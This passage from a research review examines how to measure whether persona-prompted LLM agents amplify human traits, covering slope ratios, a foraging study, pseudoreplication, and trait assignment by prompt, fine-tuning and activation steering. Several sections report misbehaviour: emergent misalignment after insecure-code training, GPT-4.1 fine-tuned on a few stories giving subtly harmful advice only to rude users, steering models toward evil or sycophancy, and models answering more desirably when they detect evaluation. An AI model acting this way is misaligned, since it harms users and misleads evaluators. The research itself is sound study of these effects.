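The slope ratio depends on that position, or dose. Suppose that unkind agents get $20 more for the bicycle than kind ones, and that the human slope is $2 per standard deviation. If the two prompts are four standard deviations apart, the agents' slope is $5 per standard deviation and the ratio is 2.5. If they are ten apart, the ratio is 1 and there is no amplification. A steep response to a prompt may therefore only mean that the prompt set an extreme level of the trait. At extreme doses, there are no people to compare the agents with. Among 764 people, only about 17 would be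 more than two standard deviations above the average on a trait, so the human slope beyond that point is largely guesswork.

One remedy is to give the agents the same questionnaire as the people and use the score to measure how strongly each agent shows a trait. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), every persona completed a 120-item Big Five questionnaire before the experiment began. The correlation between intended and measured levels was between 0.89 and 0.96 for each of the five traits. This shows that the personas came out in roughly the right order, but the correlation could be just as high if every persona scored far above its target. Matching agents to people requires converting the agents' scores into human percentiles.

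The same score may mean different things in an agent and a person. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that researchers must establish measurement invariance before comparing the two, meaning that a person and an agent with the same amount of a trait are equally likely to choose each answer to each question. Questionnaire answers may also be easier to shift than behaviour, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that the two diverge in language models. If an agent with a persona scores at the second percentile for kindness but bargains like an average person, the slope ratio will be low. That could mean that the trait shows weakly in behaviour, or that the agent never had the trait and had only learned how an unkind person would answer the questionnaire.

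Researchers can also give agents the profiles of real people. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models each simulated 1,017 agents, and each agent's prompt contained the age, gender and five trait scores of one human participant. The agents' assigned scores then have the same distribution as the human sample's, so none are more extreme than those of real people. Researchers can also estimate the slopes for people and for agents from the same trait scores.

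A model given a person's profile does not necessarily answer as that person would. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers correlated at only 0.20 with those of the people they copied, and were closer to the answers the same model gave without a profile than to the people's own. Models can also weight the parts of a profile differently from people. When Suchecki and Florès asked about personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62 per cent of what the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25 per cent in people's answers, where country mattered more. A model might therefore amplify one trait in a profile and neglect the rest.

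A model that predicts individuals well can still get the slope wrong. Hullman and colleagues show that the slope in model data equals the human slope plus a bias:

bias = covariance of the trait and the model's error / variance of the trait

A model that amplifies the effect of kindness on price might slightly overestimate the prices of unkind sellers and slightly underestimate those of kind ones. Its errors can then be small and average zero even though the slope of price against kindness is too steep. In one cited simulation, labels that were 90 per cent accurate biased a slope by about 30 per cent.

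Copying people's questionnaire scores into prompts can also make agents appear to amplify traits when they don't. The scores contain measurement error, which flattens the human slope, but agents respond to the score in their prompt as if it were exact. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 (80 per cent of the variation in its scores is real), the human slope is a fifth too low, and agents that respond exactly as people do will have a slope ratio of 1.25. Dividing the human slope by the reliability corrects for this.

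The remaining option is to match on observed behaviour. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations at different strengths and had GPT-4.1-mini rate how strongly the answers showed a trait, from 0 to 100. They used the resulting curve to choose the strength for any requested score. When they requested sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on new questions, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 13, 37, 56 and 81. The average error for three small models was about 5 to 6 points, but the method could not produce between a fifth and a half of the requested scores.

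Such a curve is necessary because the same setting can produce different amounts of a trait, depending on the trait and the model. With a later version of the method, reaching a score of 60 on Qwen3-8B took twice as much strength for evil as for inventing facts. The effect of a prompt also varies by model. In *Stable Personas*, observers rated personas of moderate intensity 10 on average when Claude played them and about 18 when DeepSeek or GPT 5.1 did.

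A rating of 60 is still not a human percentile, but it could be converted to one if the same judge rated people's answers to the same questions. Matching agents to people on behaviour can also be circular. If a researcher adjusts agents until their prices match those of unkind people, the slope ratio for prices will be 1 because of that adjustment, so she has to test a different behaviour from the one she matched on.

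Of these methods, copied profiles give the most direct estimate of a slope ratio, provided the researcher also uses a questionnaire to check how much of the trait each agent took on. Behavioural matching is better for testing whether a trait carries over from one task to another.

### A foraging task with 764 people and 800 agents

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game that 764 people had played in an earlier study. A player chooses one of nine locations in a row, with a predator at the far end. The reward is the square of the location's number, from 1 point to 81. A player who is attacked loses 10 points, and attacks become more likely the closer the player is to the predator. Players don't know the odds at first and have to learn them over 120 rounds alone, before another 60 rounds with a partner.

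All of the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that newer ones have long overtaken, and most had one of three short texts about risk in their prompts. These are the average locations in the second half of the solo rounds:

| Group | Mean location (SD) | Level | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 764 people | 4.94 (1.36) | 0 | 1 |
| 100 agents without a persona | 4.26 (0.70) | −0.50 | 0.51 |
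| 200 "averse" agents | 3.11 (0.88) | −1.35 | 0.65 |
| 200 "neutral" agents | 4.45 (0.52) | −0.36 | 0.38 |
| 400 "risky" agents | 7.18 (0.60) | +1.65 | 0.44 |
| All 800 agents with a persona | 5.48 (1.89) | +0.40 | 1.39 |

If the human averages follow a bell curve, the typical averse agent was at the 9th percentile of human risk-taking and the typical risky agent was at the 95th. The two groups were three human standard deviations apart, but the agents within each group differed much less than people do. The spread ratio of 1.39 for all 800 agents reflects the mix of personas, half of which were risky. With only neutral agents, the ratio would have been 0.38.

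We can see from these figures that a few words can separate agents widely, but we can't calculate a slope ratio. Okada and colleagues had no groups of people whose measured risk tolerance matched the three texts, so we don't know how many human standard deviations separate the texts. Suppose that risk tolerance correlates with location at 0.30 among people, the classic upper limit for the correlation between a trait and a single behaviour. A person one standard deviation higher in risk tolerance would then be 0.41 locations further along on average. If the averse and risky texts were four standard deviations apart, the agents would move 1.02 locations per standard deviation, and the slope ratio would be 2.5. The texts also state intentions, which typically correlate with behaviour at 0.47, and with that correlation the ratio would be 1.6. Amplification seems likely under either assumption,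 but both the correlation and the distance between the texts are guesses.

The choice of texts is a further obstacle. Okada and colleagues first tried eight texts on 50 agents each and estimated a risk parameter from the agents' choices, where values below 1 mean aversion to risk and values above 1 mean a taste for it. They kept three texts with well-separated values of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40, on both sides of the human estimate of 0.74, because they wanted to pair agents with different attitudes to risk. The separation in the table is therefore at least partly a result of how they selected the texts.

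The text given to the averse agents begins "You believe the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff" and asks the agent to weigh gains and losses evenly, which is not aversion to risk. Two of the eight texts did describe a cautious person, one of them mildly: "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option." Every agent given either text stayed at location 1 in every round, 2.9 standard deviations below the human average. If Okada and colleagues had kept the mild text, the averse and risky agents would have been 4.5 human standard deviations apart instead of 3.0.

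The eight texts also show that behaviour can change too unevenly with wording for a single slope to describe it. On a five-step scale from strong caution to strong boldness, the risk parameter was 0, 0, 0.70, 1.40 and 1.46. Changing the wording from balanced to mildly cautious lowered the parameter by 0.70, but changing it from mildly to strongly bold raised the parameter by only 0.06.

In the rounds with a partner, each pair foraged at the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result. People and agents both moved toward their partners, but bold people moved farther than cautious ones (0.54 locations against 0.34), while cautious agents moved farther than bold ones (0.67 against 0.36).

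People and agents also reached their compromises differently. When a person was one location further forward than their partner, they moved back by 0.37 locations in the next round, compared with 0.08 for an agent. People also responded to the partner's last move, moving back by 0.15 locations when the partner had come one location forward, so that the two met in between. The agents' response was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who saw only the average locations would have concluded that the agents compromised much as people do.

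### Why repeated runs are not separate people

The 800 agents are runs of one model with three different texts, so they are not equivalent to a sample of 764 different people. The 100 agents without a persona all had the same prompt. Their standard deviation of 0.70 comes from chance, such as which of them the predator attacked early on, and from how the model responded to that experience. The human standard deviation of 1.36 includes both chance and lasting differences between people.

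Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas to measure how much its answers varied between runs. This variation was only 12 per cent of the variation that the 31 attributes left unexplained among people. Running a persona a hundred times gives a precise estimate of how that model plays that persona, but it doesn't reproduce the variety among a hundred people who share a description.

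Lin calls it pseudoreplication to treat such runs as independent participants. He compares it to having one person read 40 sentences, which yields 40 observations but only one reader. The independent unit depends on the claim. It is a run for a claim about one model with one prompt, a persona text for a claim about a trait, and a model for a claim about language models in general. Claims about a trait need multiple persona texts because every text has peculiarities unrelated to the trait.

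Treating repeated runs of one prompt as separate participants can make the standard error far too small. Suppose a researcher runs a kind prompt and an unkind prompt 200 times each, and the prices from each prompt have a standard deviation of $1. If she counts every run as a participant, she will calculate a standard error of 10 cents for the difference in average price. But if average prices typically vary between equally kind prompts with a standard deviation of $3 because of their wording, the true standard error is about $4.20, and more runs of the same two prompts will not reduce it. Using ten wordings of each prompt would reduce it to about $1.30.

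Adding models to a study is harder than adding prompts, but Lin suggests that a study needs about 20 models for a stable estimate of how much models vary. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of memory errors, treats its six models as a sample from a larger population and attributes about 36 per cent of the variation in one kind of error to differences between models, but acknowledges that an estimate from six models is very imprecise. With only two or three models, a researcher can describe each one but can't say much about models in general.

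### A design that would measure amplification

A study of amplification needs people and agents to do the same task with the same instructions, number of rounds and information about payoffs. The people complete a trait questionnaire, and the agents receive personas at several levels of the trait, for example −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 standard deviations from the human mean. This range makes it possible to detect a nonlinear response and to compare the agents at each level with people who have similar scores. Each level needs several wordings, both to estimate how much wording matters and to help distinguish a trait from obedience to an instruction.

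The task also has to vary in its cues and its strength. In the bicycle sale, the buyer could mention that she has lost her job or leave it out, and the seller could set the price freely or be told to stay close to the listed price. Combining these options gives four versions of the sale, and every person and agent should take part in all four.

A mixed model, a type of regression that allows for observations that belong together, can then estimate the differences between the groups. With one feature of the situation, it has this form:

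behaviour = b₀ + b₁ trait + b₂ agent + b₃ situation + b₄ (agent × trait) + b₅ (trait × situation) + b₆ (agent × situation) + b₇ (agent × trait × situation) + grouping effects + error

Here "agent" is 0 for people and 1 for agents, and "situation" is 0 without the cue and 1 with it. The grouping effects account for similarities among sales by the same person, with the same persona text, or by the same model. The size of the error should be allowed to differ between people and agents, since agents usually vary less.

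The population-by-trait term, b₄, is the difference between the agents' slope and the human slope when the cue is absent, so the slope ratio there is 1 + b₄/b₁. The population-by-trait-by-situation term, b₇, is the difference in how much the cue steepens the two slopes. Suppose that the analysis gives these discounts for each standard deviation of kindness:

| | No cue | Buyer has lost her job | Added by the cue |
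|---|---|---|---|
| People | $0.50 | $2.50 | $2 |
| Agents | $4 | $5 | $1 |
| Slope ratio | 8 | 2 | |

In this invented result b₄ is $3.50 and b₇ is −$1. The agents show more kindness than people in both versions, but the buyer's misfortune affects them half as much. They are kind to everyone, which suggests that they are following a general policy of giving discounts more than responding to someone in need. A study with only the second version would have found a slope ratio of 2 and missed the agents' weaker response to misfortune.

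The size of the human sample limits how precisely amplification can be measured. If a trait correlates with behaviour at 0.20 among 764 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human slope runs from about 0.13 to 0.27 standard deviations of behaviour per standard deviation of the trait. An agent slope of exactly 0.40 on the same scale could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 times the human slope. Narrowing that range would require a larger human sample, because the agent slope in this example is already exact.

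## Assigning a trait by prompt, by training or by steering activations

To study amplification, researchers need agents with several known levels of a trait. They can set the level by describing the trait in the prompt, training it into the model's weights (the billions of stored numbers that determine how the model turns input into text), or changing the model's activations while it runs. Each method can also change something else about the agent, such as its arithmetic, that would affect the price it gets when selling a bicycle, regardless of the trait.

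Most studies use prompts, partly because AI companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) cites a review in which 130 of 153 papers on language models at a leading conference on human-computer interaction used OpenAI's closed GPT models. Evidence about training and steering comes mostly from smaller models with public weights, although OpenAI lets customers train some of its models further.

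### Adjectives and intensity levels

The prompts that Keluskar and colleagues gave their kind and unkind sellers resemble those in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues started with Goldberg's pairs of opposite adjectives and added more to fill gaps in his list, for a total of 104 adjectives. Each prompt combines several adjectives for one end of a trait with a qualifier such as "a bit", "very" or "extremely". This produces nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high.

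The prompt for level 4 of 9 in extraversion, slightly below average, includes the words "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent, a bit timid". It also contains a few lines of biography, such as "I like to garden. I like photography." Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 of these biographies so that agents with the same trait level would still differ. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts. With each prompt, the model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire one item at a time, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

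GPT-4o's questionnaire scores closely tracked the intended levels, with a correlation of 0.96 or higher for every trait. Its median agreeableness score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.66 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. The same prompts moved the median for Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model, only from 2.33 to 3.27. The "extremely unkind" prompt therefore induces the trait much more strongly in GPT-4o than in Mistral, and GPT-4o could appear to amplify the trait more simply because it started with more of it.

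The levels are also not evenly spaced around the human average. If people average 3.7 on this agreeableness scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, GPT-4o would be about five standard deviations below the average person at the lowest level but only about two above at the highest. The unkind agent would then be unlike anyone in an ordinary sample, while the kind one would resemble a very kind person, even though the two prompts look like mirror images. A researcher who assumed that the agents were two standard deviations either side of the average would overestimate the slope by a factor of 1.8.

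Describing several traits at once weakens each of them. When Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits to extremes in the same prompt, the average difference between GPT-4o's low and high scores fell from 3.5 points to 2.5. An agent given a real person's full profile may therefore show each trait less strongly than an agent prompted with that trait alone.

The adjectives also carry meanings beyond the trait itself. Those for low agreeableness include "immoral", "dishonest" and "stingy", and those for low openness include "unintelligent" and "socially conservative". If an agent with the low-openness prompt plans a project badly, it may just be following the instruction to be unintelligent. When Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, wrote social media posts as a character extremely low in openness, it described a row with a "dumb liberal" about welfare and guns, which few psychologists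 would call the core of the trait. The harshness of the words may also matter apart from their meaning. One of the negotiation experiments below tests this by describing the same character in neutral terms.

### Medium levels and statements of intention

Most people are near the middle of each trait, but most persona prompts describe someone near one end. Rahman and Desai wrote low, medium and high versions of a travel-planning assistant by combining a description of its personality with cues about its style, and assigned 50 people to each version. Participants rated the medium assistant above the low one on intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and willingness to use it again, and above the high one on intelligence and likeability.

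Users evidently noticed a difference between a medium personality and an extreme one, but the medium assistant was not necessarily at the human average. Because all five traits changed together, it is also unclear which of them mattered. Mild wording can also have a strong effect. In Okada and colleagues' foraging game, a mildly cautious text sent every agent to the safest location, as did a strongly cautious one.

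A prompt can also state what the character wants and intends to do, for example "I want to sell this bicycle today, even if I have to lower my price." This should change behaviour more than the word "agreeable" would, just as intentions affect people's behaviour more than traits do, but it is closer to an order. If the agent then lowers its price, we learn that it can follow a plan but little about how it expresses a trait.

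Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *IROTE*, tested something between an adjective and an order. They had a model write short reflections in the first person, such as "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics", and revise them over several rounds. After each round they kept the version that made the trait most visible in the model's answers. They compared the results with those of other prompts, including a made-up life story:

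| Qwen2.5-7B | Big Five questionnaire | Trait rating of its stories |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 6.78 | 3.11 |
| Life story | 8.29 | 3.85 |
| Optimised reflection | 8.32 | 4.36 |

The life story and the reflection had almost the same effect on the questionnaire, but the reflection had a much larger effect on the stories the model wrote. Two prompts that change questionnaire scores by the same amount can therefore change behaviour by different amounts. However, the reflections are poorly suited to measuring amplification, because Bai and colleagues selected them for showing the trait as strongly as possible.

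### Training a trait into the model

Developers can fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it is trained on pairs of replies to the same message and learns to make one more likely and the other less likely.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted examples that reflected how real people express their traits. They began with 846,304 Facebook posts and the Big Five scores of the authors. For each trait, they trained a copy of Llama-3-8B to write like an author with a high or low score. They then used this copy to influence another model's replies word by word:

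combined scores = base model's scores + γ × trait model's scores

The scores measure how likely each possible next word is, and a larger γ gives the trait model more influence. For each of 10,000 everyday conversations, Li and colleagues generated a high and a low reply for each of the five traits, or 100,000 replies in total. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on these replies, and for DPO they used the reply from the opposite end of the trait as the one to avoid.

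They then compared training with two kinds of prompt. One told the model which trait to show, and the other gave it ten example replies from the same data. These are the larger model's scores on a 44-item questionnaire, from 1 to 5:

| Llama-3-70B | Low agreeableness | High agreeableness | Low neuroticism | High neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten example replies | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Instruction | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
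| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| DPO | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training produces more pronounced traits than prompting. Their results support this at the low end, where scores across the five traits averaged 1.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.6 with the instruction. At the high end, every method except the example replies produced scores at or near the maximum, so the questionnaire could not have detected a difference. The smaller model, Llama-3-8B, was also less predictable. On this questionnaire it scored 3.5 after DPO for high neuroticism and 1.1 after DPO for low neuroticism, but on a longer one it scored 3.8 and 3.7.

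Training on real people's writing did not produce realistic trait levels. Li and colleagues reduced the writers' graded scores to "high" and "low" before training, so the model had no information about how high a writer scored. The trained models averaged 5.0 out of 5, which is above the average for ordinary people with high scores. The weakest method in the table, ten example replies, probably came closest to the human range. Training, especially supervised fine-tuning, did bring the correlations between the five traits closer to those in people.

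During the test, the trained models' prompts also included the name and level of the trait, so the table compares prompting alone with prompting plus training. Li and colleagues would have had to leave that line out to find out whether a trait looks less like obedience when the agent isn't told to show it.

### Weight add-ons that researchers can scale

Fine-tuning need not change the original weights. Li and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which learns a small correction and stores it separately. The correction is called an adapter. Because it is separate, a researcher can multiply it by any number before adding it:

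new weights = original weights + a × adapter

With a = 1, the model behaves as it was trained to. With a = 0 it behaves normally, and with a = −1 the correction works in reverse. Adding two adapters gives an agent two traits at once.

Adding and subtracting adapters works fairly well for the Big Five traits on small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each adapter changes its own trait more than the other four, and reversing an adapter for high neuroticism has much the same effect as training one for low neuroticism. Two adapters together produce roughly the sum of their separate effects. Large corrections make a small model worse at answering factual questions, which limits how large a correction is usable.

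Like the word "very" in a prompt, the scaling factor doesn't determine how strongly the trait will appear, so a researcher still has to measure the result. She also needs a control adapter, trained in the same way but without the trait. Even an adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged made Llama-3.1-8B apologise for correct answers almost as often as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Without that control, she would have attributed most of the apologies to agreeableness. Ordinary adapters also apply the same correction in every situation, while some later designs adjust it to the situation.

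### How a narrow trait spreads

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the training examples never covered. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed explanation, which is that training a model on examples a malicious persona would write makes the model more like that persona in general.

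*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about people can have a similar effect. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until the other person becomes rude, and then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The rest are harmless. Another model, playing a user, then asked the trained GPT-4.1 for help with medicine, code, money and other subjects in scenarios that were not in the stories.

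GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users, although fewer than 2 per cent of the training stories contained such advice. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. Without any harmful stories in training, the rate with rude users was below 1 per cent. A larger share of harmful stories produced a higher rate, so the experimenters had some control over how often the model gave harmful advice, but there is no comparison with how often insulted people would do the same.

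Insults served as a cue that brought out a hidden tendency in this model, much as trait activation theory would predict. A researcher using a polite questionnaire would probably have missed it.

The stories do not need to state the trait. In another experiment, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hinted that they were reluctant, for instance by describing fingers that paused over the keyboard. After training on stories like this, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks less often when it had an alternative.

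How much of a trait a model picks up in training also depends on which character shows it. The default Assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, while an unhelpful persona, set by a system prompt, learned more from dismissive characters. The Assistant also picked up more from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at less famous ones. The same training data might therefore lead an agent to show a trait strongly as the default Assistant and weakly once its prompt assigns a different character, or the other way round.

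Changing one trait can also affect other behavior in ways that human psychology would not suggest. An adapter that lowered agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests more often, even though psychologists usually count compliance as part of agreeableness. The reason may be that agreeableness also includes concern for others.

### Steering activations

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Many traits seem to be represented as directions in these activations. If so, adding numbers in the direction of kindness makes the model's next words kinder, without any instruction in the prompt. Researchers call such a direction a persona vector.

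To find one, Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave a model two opposing prompts, one that called for the trait and one that discouraged it. Each trait had 20 questions and five phrasings of the prompt. A second model scored the answers for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only those that were coherent and fitted the prompt. They then averaged the activations at one layer over each group of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

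persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To steer the model, they added a scaled version of this vector while it was writing:

new activations = old activations + c × typical length of the activations × (persona vector / its length)

Suppose that activations were only two numbers, and that they averaged (4, 1) in kind answers and (1, 5) in unkind ones. The vector for kindness would be the difference between them, (3, −4), which has a length of 5. If activations typically had a length of 10, a coefficient c of 0.1 would add (0.6, −0.8) at every step, which is one tenth as long as the activations. A negative c would push the model toward unkindness.

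Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this method to study when traits first appear in a model. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), rudeness and humour at 17 points during the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors existed after 0.22 per cent of that training, although humour took much longer to develop than evil. Some of the early vectors changed the behaviour of the finished chatbot. This supports Anthropic's theory that a model learns its characters from human text, and that later training selects among them.

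Steering appeals to researchers studying amplification because the agent is given no description of its character to follow. But researchers compute the steering vector from answers a model gave when prompted with such descriptions. If those answers were caricatures, steering will push the agent toward a caricature too.

The coefficient also has no natural meaning, so Jin and colleagues calibrated their method in *Persona Dosing* to reach a requested trait score. They replaced the single fixed push with three smaller ones. A trained network computes each push's direction from the current activations and a written description of the trait. The network needs few examples. For each model, they used 150 for each of seven traits, plus 200 general ones.

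A request for a sycophancy score of 60 sets only the average. An agent could meet it by scoring 60 on every answer, which would make it mildly sycophantic all the time. It could also score 100 on 60 per cent of answers and 0 on the rest, and so be extremely sycophantic on some questions and normal on others. Testing whether agents are more consistent than people requires the full distribution of scores, as in Fleeson's studies of people.

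### Traits that resist, and traits with no room left

Safety training makes some traits hard to produce. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 weakened only the steering vector for rudeness. After later training on preference pairs, the vectors for evil and sycophancy lost much of their effect, though they still worked to some extent.

Jin and colleagues found stronger resistance. They recorded the highest trait score that each method could reach while the answers stayed coherent, with a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100:

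| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, fixed vector | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Evil, trained controller | 43.0 | 71.5 | 68.9 |
| Sycophancy, fixed vector | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Sycophancy, trained controller | 90.5 | 87.2 | 94.4 |

Qwen3-8B became extremely sycophantic but hardly evil at all with a fixed vector, whereas it became both with the trained controller. A method can therefore fail to bring out a trait that the model is capable of showing. This is a particular risk in research on the D factor. If an agent stays fair despite a malevolent persona, the method may not have given it much of the trait, and a low slope ratio would then reflect that failure.

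The opposite problem arises when a model already scores near the top of the scale for a trait. Without any persona, Llama-3-70B scored 4.6 out of 5 for agreeableness. An instruction to be agreeable raised this to 4.9, while an instruction to be disagreeable lowered it to 1.5, a change about ten times as large. If an agreeable seller behaves just like a seller without a persona, the likely reason is that the default seller was already agreeable. Giving the model ten examples of agreeable replies reduced its score to 4.4, presumably because the people the examples came from were less agreeable than the chatbot.

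A middling score can also mislead. Llama-3-8B without a persona scored 3.0 or 3.1 for all five traits. A model that chose the middle answer every time would get the same result, so these scores do not necessarily show a balanced personality.

### Side effects on ability

An agent with a persona may behave differently because the persona has made it less capable. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B tests of mathematics, common sense and other kinds of reasoning. Without a persona, it scored 59.8 on the mathematics tests. With one, its scores were:

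| Mathematics | Low conscientiousness | High conscientiousness | Low neuroticism | High neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 32.1 | 53.2 | 61.8 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.5 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 22.1 |

Prompting the model to be neurotic halved its score, and training it for neuroticism with DPO cut the score by almost two thirds. Supervised fine-tuning for the same trait barely changed the score, though all three methods raised neuroticism to the maximum on the questionnaire. Showing the trait therefore does not necessarily reduce ability.

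Li and colleagues point out that the pattern resembles findings from human research, in which conscientious people do better at many mental tasks and anxious people do worse. The resemblance may be superficial, because a model playing a careless character can give careless answers as part of the role, whereas careless people make mistakes they would rather avoid. The size of the effect also varied so much between methods that it can hardly be a property of the trait itself.

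Some of the gains after supervised fine-tuning are also suspicious. The model's common-sense score rose from 53.7 to between 73 and 80, depending on the trait it had learned. Training on 100,000 short conversations is unlikely to have taught it that much about the world, so it may have learned to answer in a format that the test could score.

Handa, Wu and colleagues, in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, ranked the methods differently using two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They too found that fine-tuning produced the strongest traits, but it also harmed performance on other tasks. Prompts produced strong traits with little loss of performance, and steering produced traits nearly as strong as the other methods did. The results may differ from Li and colleagues' because of the size of the models, the training data or the tests. No method reliably preserves a model's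 abilities, so researchers have to check each one on the model they use.

In the bicycle sale, a neurotic agent might accept a bad offer because it is acting anxiously or because it has miscalculated its profit. Giving every persona a short arithmetic test with no social content would help to separate the two. If an agent gets the sums right and still accepts the bad offer, that is better evidence of a trait.

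### How long the trait lasts

A prompt affects only the conversation it belongs to, and its influence can fade as the conversation grows. In a small test with Llama-3.1-8B, a system prompt that lowered openness had lost its effect by the end of a 15-turn conversation. An adapter and a method that limits the model's activations both kept openness low throughout. This is to be expected, because an adapter or a steering vector acts on every word the model writes, while each new message puts more text between the prompt and the model's next reply.

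People also drift from their assigned manner, as Vaccaro and Curhan observed of human negotiators, but they return to their own characters when they tire. An agent returns to the default Assistant, which is usually kind, when the prompt's influence weakens. Kind agents would therefore change little over a long negotiation while unkind agents became kinder, and the slope of price against kindness would shrink for reasons unrelated to how the agents express the trait.

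Adapters and steering vectors have a stable effect only while the rest of the system stays the same. When Jin and colleagues trained their Qwen3-8B controller further, the setting needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so the old setting would have produced much more sycophancy. Users of commercial chatbots have the same problem whenever a company updates a model without changing its name, and they cannot inspect the weights to see what changed. A study lasting several weeks should therefore record the exact model version and measure the trait again at the end, preferably late in a conversation as well as at its start.

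## Checking that the trait took hold: questionnaires and behaviour

An experimenter who wants people to feel hurried can tell them they are late and then ask how rushed they feel. Psychologists call the second step a manipulation check. It measures whether the experiment changed what it was supposed to change, separately from the main result. If the kind and unkind sellers get the same price for the bicycle, an experimenter without this check can't tell whether kindness has no effect on price or the unkind prompt failed to produce an unkind seller.

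The usual check on a persona is a personality questionnaire, and a model prompted to be agreeable usually scores as agreeable. One reason is that the prompt and the questionnaire use similar words. The 44-item Big Five Inventory includes the items "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" and "likes to cooperate with others", and a prompt that describes a very kind and cooperative seller already contains the answers to both. If models learn to simulate characters, as Anthropic's theory holds, another reason is that a model continuing a text about a kind person will give a kind person's answers. The published questionnaires may also have been in the models' training data, as *FATE-5* (2026), a study of how to set trait levels precisely, points out.

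Even without a persona, models tend to give answers that make them look good. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes experiments in which several models' Big Five scores became more socially desirable once the models could infer that they were being evaluated. If a model fails the questionnaire, the persona has probably not taken hold, but a pass is weaker evidence because the persona may have changed only the model's answers.

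### The Personality Illusion

In September 2025, Pengrui Han, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues tested this possibility in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 18 models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of a goal. Six were small models before post-training, six were the same models after post-training, and six were larger post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered every question 27 times, three times for each combination of three generic system prompts and three temperatures (a setting that controls randomness).

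On questionnaires, post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than models without post-training did. Their answers also varied less from run to run on every trait except agreeableness.

The 12 post-trained models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

| Task | What the model does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | Risk-taking |
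| Moral dilemmas | Answers yes or no, then answers again after a user argues for the opposite | Sycophancy |
| Factual questions | Gives an answer and its confidence, then rates its confidence again | Honesty about what it knows |
| Word sorting | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Implicit bias |

About 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance would make about 5 per cent significant, so the scores did have some connection with behaviour. But only 52 per cent of the significant associations ran in the direction known from research on people, which is about what chance would produce. Larger models did somewhat better. The share of all associations, significant or not, that ran in the human direction was 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3-235B, although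 only the last was clearly above 50 per cent.

This part of the study is a hard test to pass because the runs of each model differed only in temperature, random variation and generic prompts. It is like testing whether small day-to-day changes in one person's questionnaire answers predict how that person plays cards. A persona creates much larger differences, so the paper's last experiment is more relevant to assigned traits.

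Han and colleagues gave the models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, or a self-regulated persona and measured risk-taking. They wrote each persona in three styles from earlier research. They then used the scores to predict whether a run had the persona or a default prompt. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient (beta) was 3.95, so the odds that the persona was present were about 52 times as high when the score was one standard deviation higher. For sycophancy, beta was 0.03, so the odds were 1.03 times as high. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two times out of three (p = 0.67).

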